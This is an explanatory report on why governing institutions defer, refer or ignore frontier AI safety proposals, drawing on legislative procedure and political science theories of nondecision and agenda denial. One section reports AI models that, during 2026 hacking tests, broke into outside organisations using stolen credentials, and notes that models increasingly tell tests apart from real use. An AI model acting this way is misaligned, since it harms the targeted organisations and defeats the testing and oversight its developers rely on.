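# How AI safety proposals get deferred, referred to other bodies or left unaddressed by governing institutions

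## What it means for a proposal to be deferred, referred or left unaddressed

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Legislators, researchers and advocacy groups have submitted many proposals for reducing the risks of these models to parliaments, regulators and international bodies, most of them since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Few of these proposals have become law or been voted down. An institution defers a proposal when it postpones the decision, or the date on which an adopted rule applies, without rejecting it. It refers a proposal when it passes it to another body, such as a committee, an expert group, a standards organisation or an international forum. It leaves a proposal unaddressed when it takes no action on it.

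### What safety proposals ask for

The most familiar demand is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a detailed version in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Department of Energy would run the tests. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on request, and nobody could release a covered system without taking part. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

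Incident reporting would require developers to notify a public authority when a model causes harm or gets outside the limits set for it. Independent audits would have outside examiners check a company's models and safety practices, so the public doesn't have to rely on the company's own account. Both were among the leading proposals in Congress in early December 2026, along with federal safety standards and transparency rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

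Some members of Congress also want companies to preserve a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach. In Britain, amendments to a cyber security bill proposed by members of the House of Lords would instead let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026). Liability rules apply after the event. They make a developer pay for harm that its model causes, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. A few bills go further and would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most tasks and could escape human control.

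### The harms, and the incidents of 2026

Some of the harms behind these demands are much better documented than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Proposals about frontier models mostly concern the first two. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. A later overview, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), rates misuse and crime as a source of substantial actual harm, with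 incident numbers still rising fast.

Loss of control is the most disputed of the harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this. It also describes a weakness in pre-deployment testing, the main remedy. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

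On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and that they ran with reduced guardrails because the test environment was supposed to be isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, recounts that OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs in the preceding weeks. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and on 30 July disclosed break-ins at three organisations. Meta disclosed one on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed, only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked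 three companies in May. Six days later Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to report it. Industry critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies rather than on the models, and Meta attributed its case to a misconfigured test. By the autumn every institution discussed below was responding to the disclosures.

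Whether the break-ins were losses of control depends on the definition. They do not obviously meet the scientific review's definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, but they easily meet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, which includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A duty to report loss of control could therefore have covered all of the summer's incidents or none of them, depending on how the term was defined. A legislature that adopts such a duty but leaves the definitions for later has not yet settled which incidents must be reported.

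### How a bill moves and where it can stop

In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority in the elected chamber, so a bill's fate depends heavily on what ministers choose to introduce and find time for. The British sequence, set out in the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*, has five steps in each House:

- First reading makes the text public. There is no debate and no vote.
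- At second reading members debate the bill for the first time and vote on whether it should proceed.
- A committee then goes through it clause by clause.
- At report stage the whole House considers further amendments.
- Third reading ends with the last vote.

The two Houses exchange amendments until they agree on one text, which becomes law when the monarch formally approves it, a step called royal assent. Parliament seldom defeats a government bill. The last defeat at second reading was in 1986, and the last at third reading was in 1977. Ministers can also publish a draft bill and let a committee take evidence on it before first reading, which can improve the text but takes time.

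A bill can fail because Parliament runs out of time to pass it. Parliament works in sessions, and prorogation, the formal end of a session, stops nearly all unfinished business. *Carrying over bills in Parliament*, a British government guide, describes the exception in the Commons: the House may carry a bill into the next session, but only a minister's bill and only once, and proceedings lapse twelve months after first reading unless the House extends them. The Institute for Government's *What happens to legislation when Parliament is prorogued?* explains that no ordinary public bill survives a dissolution, which ends the whole parliament before an election. The MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September 2026, cannot be carried into the next session because it is a private member's bill, one introduced by a member who is not a minister.

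Canada has similar rules for government bills and more lenient ones for private members' bills. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*, government bills unfinished at prorogation are "entirely terminated" unless the House reinstates them by unanimous consent or by passing a motion. Private members' bills from the Commons have continued from session to session since 2003. Dissolution ends both kinds of bill. These rules apply to bills on any subject, not only AI. The Hill Times' *Legislation off life support* (2025) counted twenty-five government bills that died together in January 2025. They included an online harms bill, which Mondaq's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* notes was the government's second attempt at the law after the first version died in 2021.

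In the US Congress, a single person or a minority can stop a bill at several points. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route. A new bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, so its chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Bills that pass this stage join a calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate, but many are never taken up.

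The majority party's leaders largely control the schedule in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, one member can place a "hold" on a bill by signalling an objection to taking it up without a vote. Opponents can also filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a final vote, and stopping them usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days. Both chambers must then pass the same text. The President may veto it, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

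A bill has to complete every step within one two-year Congress. A committee chair can stop it by never scheduling a hearing, which leaves no decision on record, whereas a veto or a lost vote is public. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed that referral as the latest action.

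### Six outcomes that are not rejection

Open rejection means that someone with authority refuses a proposal in public, at a known time and usually with reasons. The British government did this with the Lords' kill-switch amendments. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office told BBC News that the country cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The amendments can still proceed without the government's support, though they are much less likely to pass, and their supporters know which argument they have to answer. The six outcomes below give a proposal's supporters less to respond to.

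| Outcome | Example | How it differs from rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Never introduced | British ministers promised a law on the most powerful models and brought no bill to Parliament. | There is no text to vote down. |
| Held in committee | The Senate Commerce Committee received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in 2025 and had taken no recorded step by June 2026. | The chair need not explain, and can take the bill up at any time before the Congress ends. |
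| Lapsed at the end of a session | Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died at the prorogation of January 2025. | The calendar ended the bill, and a government may start again. |
| Referred to another body | California's governor turned to an expert group after he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. | The veto was a rejection, but the request for advice kept the wider question open. |
| Adopted, with the details or start date postponed | The European Union passed its AI Act and later moved back the start of some duties. | The law stands, but the postponed duties do not yet bind anyone. |
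| Replaced by voluntary commitments | In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal and external safety auditors. | The government endorses the aim and leaves out the obligation. |

A proposal can meet several of these outcomes in turn. A bill that sits in committee until the Congress ends also lapses, and a voluntary accord may be the reason legislators don't introduce a bill. The Associated Press reported that the September accord left future regulation possible, so the accord is a substitute only as long as no regulation follows it.

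Even a bill that passes can defer the harder question. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose testing at once but leave permanent oversight for later. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend an oversight framework to Congress, and the testing programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's sponsors say testing should come first because regulatory decisions should rest on test results.

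### When a delay counts as avoidance

None of the six outcomes proves that an institution avoided a decision. Legislatures exist to deliberate, and most bills on most subjects fail because time runs out. An institution can fairly be accused of avoidance only if it knew about a specific proposal, such as a bill, a formal recommendation or a promise of its own. An idea that was merely in circulation does not qualify.

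The institution must also have been able to act. An expert panel cannot impose a fine, and a British backbencher cannot carry a bill into the next session. Inaction is better evidence when it comes from a committee chair, who can call a hearing, or a minister with a majority, who can introduce a bill.

How much time has to pass is harder to define. One measure is the institution's own calendar, since a proposal that has been pending for a full two-year Congress has had a chance to be considered. Another is the speed of the technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A delay that would be normal in pensions law can leave a rule on frontier models aimed at systems that nobody still uses.

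An institution that asks for particular evidence by a particular date is deliberating, and outsiders can check whether it decides once the evidence arrives. If it gives no reasons, or gives new ones whenever the old ones are met, it is more likely to be avoiding the decision. But other business may also have taken up its time. The death of a Canadian AI bill along with twenty-four other bills is weak evidence of anyone's attitude to AI, and it helps to check whether the same body found time for similarly important business in the same months. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the word "nondecision" to mean the suppression of a challenge before it reaches open choice, which is a stronger claim than avoidance and needs its own evidence. Even if an institution did avoid a decision, waiting may not have been a mistake, because a rule made too early can entrench measures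 that do not work.

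## How issues are kept from being decided: nondecision theory and its critics

Since the early 1960s, political scientists have argued about whether keeping an issue off the agenda (the set of issues that officials are seriously considering) is a form of power, and about what would prove it. The dispute matters for AI proposals because a bill that never gets a vote leaves little evidence of what stopped it. Company pressure, a minister's other priorities and lack of interest can all have the same result.

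### Power before a decision

The argument began with Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl judged people influential if they got their own proposals adopted or stopped other people's. Different people were influential in each field, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Scholars who shared his view that power was widely spread became known as pluralists.

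A year earlier, E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) had suggested what Dahl's method could miss. The book starts from the idea that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The losing side wants to draw in bystanders, and the winning side wants to keep the matter private. Institutions make some conflicts easier to pursue than others. A legislature whose two parties divide over taxes, for instance, has established routines for a tax dispute but few for a question that splits both parties internally. Schattschneider called this the "mobilization of bias" and wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

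Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned the idea against Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They accepted that winning an open dispute is one face of power. The other, they argued, is limiting public debate to issues that don't threaten the group doing the limiting, which a group can do without meaning to. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, or expect that nobody will support him or that the college's procedures will shelve his proposal for good. A researcher who counted the votes at that meeting would find no dispute. Stone (2006) describes the article as a third way between the pluralists and the elitists, who thought that a small group dominated each city.

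The following year, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined nondecision-making more fully in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. It occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from "deciding not to decide". Under the 1963 definition, a committee chair who reads a bill and leaves it off the schedule has made an ordinary decision with a negative result, because a nondecision would have kept the bill from reaching him.

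They drew an example from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there kept quiet about their grievances, so nobody had to refuse them anything. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals.

The 1963 article also defines "power" narrowly. One person has power over another only if they want different things and the second gives way for fear of a penalty the first could impose. Bachrach and Baratz used "authority" for cases in which the second person finds the request reasonable by his own standards, and "influence" for cases in which neither fear nor reasoning explains the change of course, such as deference to someone admired. Suppose a legislator drops an AI safety bill after meeting a developer. If she fears that the company will pay for her opponent's campaign,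 the company has exercised power. If it has convinced her that the tests in the bill would not work, it has exercised authority, and if she simply defers to famous engineers, it is influence. The bill is dropped in all three cases, but Bachrach and Baratz thought researchers could tell such cases apart without reading minds, just as courts infer intent from conduct.

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), a book about race and poverty in Baltimore, they changed the definition. A nondecision became a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, including a challenge that people have already voiced. They described four forms:

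- Force, such as the violence against civil rights workers in the American South.
- Threatened penalties or offered rewards, which include co-opting a critic by giving him a post.
- The use of an existing norm, rule or procedure against the demand. Opponents may call it unpatriotic, or send it to a committee for long and detailed study.
- A change to the rules or prevailing values that puts new barriers in front of later challenges.

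The wider 1970 definition also covers cases in which officials weaken a demand while carrying out a policy they have adopted. Referring a proposal to an expert group or postponing a start date can therefore be a nondecision under this definition, though seldom under the 1963 one. A referral counts only if it thwarts the challenge, so it is not a nondecision if the committee reports on time and its findings lead to a vote.

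### Demands that never form

Steven Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz's account was incomplete because they still looked for a grievance, even a quietly held one. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective use of power prevents people from forming a grievance at all, by shaping what they want and believe until they accept an arrangement that harms them. He called this the third dimension of power. The first two are power in open disputes, which Dahl studied, and control of the agenda.

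To show that power has shaped what people want, a researcher has to establish what they would have wanted if they had been free to judge, and how somebody prevented them from wanting it. Both are hard to establish. Residents who tolerate a smoky factory may be misinformed, or they may have decided that their wages matter more than the smoke. Lukes relied on a notion of "real interests" to distinguish these cases, and his critics asked who was entitled to say what those interests were. In the second edition of his book (2005), he conceded that he had treated each person's interests as if they never conflicted with one another.

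Lukes's third dimension of power has rather little to explain in the case of frontier AI proposals, since legislators and advocacy groups state their demands openly and often. The general public has views too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Wanting regulation in general is different from demanding pre-deployment testing or liability rules, so Lukes's argument might still apply to those specific measures. But researchers would have to rule out that most people have never heard of these measures before attributing the public's silence on them to power.

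### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known test of the theory is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in northern Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. He set out to explain why East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949 but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

U.S. Steel had built Gary in the first decade of the century and remained its dominant employer, while East Chicago had several steel firms. Crenson found few signs that U.S. Steel had fought regulation. Its executives mostly declined to take a position. One campaigner recalled that they would nod, agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight would have helped his side.

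Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel didn't need to act. Local people knew how much the city depended on the company and expected it to dislike pollution controls, so for years few of them pressed the issue. When officials eventually drafted an ordinance, they took into account what they thought the company would accept. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz had discussed it in 1963 as a complication in measuring power, because a person who always gets his way may be asking only for things that others will grant.

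Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked. Crenson argued that such organisations prefer benefits they can give to particular supporters, such as jobs and contracts. Clean air benefits everyone, whether or not they support the party, so party leaders gained little by taking it up.

Comparing two cities cannot establish which of these differences mattered, so Crenson added a survey of leaders in 51 American cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a public issue where local leaders believed industry was powerful, even after he accounted for measured pollution. It was also less likely to become an issue where industry stayed silent about it. The survey makes chance a poor explanation for what happened in Gary. But it measured industry's reputation for power rather than its actual power, and leaders may have called industry powerful because they had seen it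 go unregulated.

Critics argued that the same facts could also mean that steelworkers in Gary understood the choice and preferred secure jobs to cleaner air, in which case the city's inaction reflected what its residents wanted. Lukes replied that nobody would choose to breathe poison if they could avoid it without losing their jobs. That is surely true, but the dispute was over whether cleaner air would have meant losing jobs.

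Some testimony from the same district describes how the fear of losing jobs worked. In 1969 Carl Weigand, the acting head of air pollution control, was dealing with a smelting plant in the Hammond and Whiting area, near Gary. According to Indiana History Blog's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018), he told a local newspaper that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move the operation, and officials would leave the pollution rules unenforced. This is one official's general complaint, and it concerns enforcement rather than the passing of an ordinance. But a researcher could trace a telephone call, unlike the silence that Crenson attributed to U.S. Steel.

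More recent work on the same period looks for causes inside government. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey built a strong system of air pollution control after the Second World War while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Both states were heavily industrial and worried about keeping their economies competitive. She attributes the difference to the institutions each state had inherited and how these shaped its bureaucratic politics. If places with similar industries can diverge for administrative reasons, a gap like the one between Gary and East Chicago isn't enough to show that a company caused it.

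### The pluralist objection and the tests it left

Crenson's book appeared during a dispute over method. Nelson Polsby had argued in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher without a rule for choosing among them will pick the absent policies he would have liked to see. Polsby suggested one acceptable rule: study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted and not obtained.

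Richard Merelman (1968) complained that no evidence could count against the theory. If a supposed elite loses a public dispute, its accuser can say the issue was never important to it, and if no dispute occurs, that the elite suppressed one. Raymond Wolfinger (1971) concentrated on the practical difficulties. People stay out of politics because they are content, badly informed, busy or sure they would lose, and a researcher who sees only inactivity can't tell which.

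Anticipated reactions raise a further problem, since elected officials are supposed to anticipate how voters will react. A mayor who never proposes a tax rise because the public would hate it is arguably doing his job. The theory needs a way to distinguish him from a mayor who never proposes pollution controls because one employer would hate them.

In their replies, proponents of the theory conceded some points. Bachrach and Baratz admitted in 1963 that a nondecision is invisible, but held that researchers can observe both the latent issue and the bias that acts on it. They also expected the process to become easier to see once a suppressed issue surfaced, because defenders of existing arrangements would then have to use their advantages deliberately. In 1970 they conceded that a researcher who finds no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. Frederick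 Frey, answering Wolfinger in 1971, suggested comparing similar communities, so that researchers would have to explain why an issue was absent from one of them.

Pluralists and their critics could both accept three kinds of evidence: a grievance that somebody voiced, a comparable place that acted, and a traceable act of blocking. The Gary case includes the first two but not the third, which is why scholars still disagree about what Crenson proved.

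Public demands for action on AI are plentiful. The European Union, which has put duties on the developers of general-purpose models into law, can be compared with Britain or the United States, although it differs from them in much more than the strength of its AI industry. Acts that block proposals are much harder to document. A recorded "hold" in the US Senate or a minister's instruction to drop a bill would count, but would show only who stopped the proposal, not why. A senator can object to a bill because a company asked him to, or because he thinks the bill is bad.

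### Agenda denial

Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross avoided part of this problem by studying what opponents do after a demand has become public. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), they ranked these tactics by how burdensome they are to use.

The tactic that takes the least effort is to ignore the demand. Officials can decline to meet the group behind it, deny that a problem exists, or treat a harmful event as an isolated incident. If the demand persists, opponents may try symbolic concessions, which Cobb and Ross call placation. They acknowledge the concern, appoint a committee to study it, publicise a small measure that doesn't address the main problem, or say they lack the power to act. Opponents can also attack by disputing the facts or questioning the honesty and competence of the people making the demand. The tactics that take the most effort are economic or legal threats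 and, at the extreme, arrest and violence.

Schattschneider's point about bystanders helps explain the order. An attack gives the other side publicity and may bring new people into the dispute, while silence does neither. The campaigner in Gary who wished for a fight understood this. Appointing a study committee is a bigger concession than silence, because it means admitting that there is something to study. But the committee moves the matter out of public view and can outlast the policy window, John Kingdon's term for a short period in which action is possible.

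The "cultural" in the title refers to struggles over how to describe a problem. Under Cobb and Ross's scheme, explanations that blame the AI break-ins of 2026 on misconfigured tests or poor security could be classed as tactics, because they turn a question about dangerous models into one about careless engineering, but they could also be correct. The scheme classifies behaviour and doesn't reveal motives, so a label such as "placation" needs support from what happens afterwards.

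US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider what they receive, but one study suggests that they often acknowledge a comment without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Many of the comments they cited and rejected came from well-resourced groups, so this does not happen only to weak groups.

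### Early evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of agenda-setting by AI companies. The researchers studied regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, lobbying is not capture in itself, and neither is a bad policy that industry did not influence.

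They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a table of channels through which industry might influence policy, invited additions and asked which channels mattered most. The counts below are for the channels that interviewees named most often, plus two that they rarely named.

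| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the debate, for example as a race with China, or offer their own voluntary policies as the model for rules. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials at private meetings, dinners and panels. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and control the computing power that it needs. |
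| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and data, or answer official questions slowly. |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical expertise or to the prestige of executives. |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials indirectly, through the press. |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay or disrupt a formal process. |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess. |

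Agenda-setting is the channel closest to nondecision theory, and Wei and colleagues cite "Two Faces of Power" among their sources for it. Some of their interviewees' accounts fit the theory well. In these accounts, companies steer discussion towards technical details, where they know more than any legislator. One interviewee compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another said that developers disown uses such as policing and surveillance so that regulators look elsewhere.

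Only one interviewee raised procedural obstruction, the channel closest to outright delay, and suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. Wei and colleagues credit that interview as their source for the channel, so the other experts may not have been shown it, and the low count is weak evidence that obstruction was rare. In early 2024, when there were few frontier AI bills to obstruct, these experts saw industry's influence more in how people talked about regulation than in how particular bills were handled.

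The study supports less than its title might suggest. The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts, and the interviewees reported what they believed. The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how much it changed any policy. None of the interviewees represented the companies. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues also warn against that conclusion. The interviewees proposed 14 goals for regulation, so they may not have agreed on which outcomes harm the public. Their main worry was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the popular theory that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

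Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most frequent categories were framing public debate and either breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

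These counts describe what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, but they still urge policymakers and the public to treat it as an emergency. Their introduction lists the delay of the United Kingdom's AI bill among examples of governments undermining regulation. Polsby would have objected to this example, because a delay could result from industry pressure or from half a dozen other causes, and it is not evidence until somebody shows which one applied.

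In the third study, Tran and colleagues looked for information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. They extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal requests for comment related to AI. Businesses cited less evidence than almost every other group. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are an unlikely means of capture, though they point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

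They also suggest that the thin citations conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and that these calls may be a tactic for delay. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't follow from the data, because a company can write a poorly sourced comment and still sincerely want better evidence before the government acts.

Tran and colleagues included a request for comment only if the agency later produced some response, such as guidance or a report, because they took this as a sign of serious engagement. This excludes requests that an agency opened and then dropped, where nondecisions are more likely to be found, and so limits what the study can show about them.

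## Why governments delay, delegate and refer

A proposal can wait for years without anyone trying to suppress it, because ministers and legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time and often lack the knowledge to write technical rules, and agencies have to follow slow procedures. Political scientists have studied these causes of delay for half a century, mostly in fields such as pollution, transport and national security. Their findings help to show whether an AI proposal is moving unusually slowly.

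### Limited attention

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on US health and transport policy. He wanted to know why some ideas suddenly received serious attention while others, apparently just as good, did not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, a crisis, a new statistic or complaints about an existing programme persuade officials that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups.

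A policy window opens when the three streams meet. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has become prominent. The window closes when officials feel they have done something, when the news moves on or when a sympathetic minister leaves. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close before anybody uses them. The framework explains past events much better than it predicts future ones, because researchers often recognise a window only once a law has passed.

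Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public concern about a problem follows a cycle that only loosely tracks how bad the problem is. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved. Interest falls as people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought this cycle most likely when a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others. Frontier AI arguably fits this description, since many people use AI products and few have suffered serious harm from them.

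If Downs is right, a government that waits a year after an incident may find that the demand for action has gone. Peters and Hogwood (1985) checked the pattern against the record of US government organisations and found that activity in a policy area, such as setting up or reorganising agencies, usually peaked during the period of greatest public concern or the one just after it. Downs also noted that programmes and agencies founded while the public is alarmed tend to outlast the alarm, which gives campaigners a reason to prefer a permanent body to a promise.

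In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy in a field usually changes very little for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. In the quiet periods, a small group of specialists controls the subject, helped by its favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power in the United States was one of their main cases. After the Second World War, the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy with little outside interference. Critics who failed to persuade them took their case to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

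Political scientists call this search for a friendlier institution "venue shopping". Companies and their critics can both do it. An AI developer that dislikes a state's law can ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides it, and a campaigner who fails in Congress can go to a state legislature. A referral also changes the venue, since a standards organisation's members differ from a parliament's and judge arguments by different criteria. Because policy tends to stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly, a few years without a law are weak evidence of what would happen after a shock.

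### When disasters change policy

Thomas Birkland called such shocks focusing events. He limited the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal a risk of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's size was a poor predictor of its effect on policy, which depended heavily on who was already organised around the subject.

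The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 helped bring about the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990. Environmental groups were well organised and had pictures of oiled birds to show, and Congress already had draft legislation because it had been arguing over oil spill liability for more than a decade. Hurricanes killed far more people, but few national groups campaigned for stronger buildings or limits on coastal development, and Congress tended to concentrate on relief money. After a nuclear accident, two established camps repeated what they already believed. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, also found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event, so they spend the weeks after a disaster arguing over what it means.

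Attention to one danger can reduce attention to another. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a summary of Birkland's research, the American government's focus on terrorism after September 11 weakened its ability to handle natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. His later work treats learning as building up over several events, so governments may change little after the first disaster of a kind but a great deal after the third.

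The AI break-ins of 2026 only partly meet Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but some came to light months later, and they produced no images and few identifiable victims. But advocacy groups already existed and bills were ready, as they had been before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Birkland's cases suggest that this preparation could matter more than the modest damage.

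### Leaving the details to somebody else

Even when a legislature acts, it rarely settles every detail. Members of Congress can write detailed rules in committee, which takes time and requires expertise that few of them have. Or they can give the job to an agency, which knows more but may produce a policy they dislike. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared this choice to a manufacturer's decision whether to make a part or buy it. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), they tested this idea on more than 250 major US laws enacted between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they counted how many of the main provisions gave authority to the executive branch, then adjusted for limits such as deadlines and reporting duties.

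Congress delegated more on technically complicated subjects, and less when the President came from the other party. Both results fit the theory, since complexity makes expertise more valuable and a hostile president makes an agency less trustworthy. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, examined significant laws from the same years and found more delegation on issues that normally attract little public attention. AI is both complicated and prominent, so its complexity suggests more delegation and its prominence suggests less. These findings also cover only laws that passed, so they cannot show how often a disagreement over delegation stopped a bill from passing.

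Delegation can also save a bill that would otherwise fail. Legislators who cannot agree on which tests a developer must run may still agree that it must run "appropriate" ones. Each side then hopes to win the argument later, before the agency or in court. Governments turn to standards organisations for similar reasons. Engineers from the affected companies know the technology, and their employers pay for their time. But these bodies usually work by consensus, which is slow, and the companies with the most at stake can afford to attend the most meetings.

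Whether delegation postpones a duty depends on what happens if the other body does nothing. Under most laws, the duty has no force until the agency writes its rule. Congress departed from this in 1984, when it amended the law on hazardous waste. It set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the dumping of particular wastes on land, with strict bans to take effect automatically if the agency missed a deadline. Companies that wanted something milder than a ban then had a reason to want the rule finished.

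### Avoiding blame, and letting rules age

Politicians also delegate to protect themselves. R. Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that voters notice losses more than gains of the same size, so politicians will often pass up credit to escape blame. The eight strategies he listed for avoiding blame include keeping a risky question off the agenda, passing it to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and adopting an automatic rule so that nobody has to make the painful choice each year.

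A minister who imposes a strict rule on frontier AI could visibly lose a factory or research laboratory, while nobody could credit the minister with preventing an accident that never happened. If there were no rule and an accident happened, the minister would be blamed. If Weaver's argument is right, ministers will therefore hesitate before an accident and act hastily after one. This is hard to test on any single decision, because a minister who refers a question to experts to avoid it looks just like one who wants advice. The reporting date helps somewhat, since an inquiry timed to finish just after an election deserves more suspicion than one due before it.

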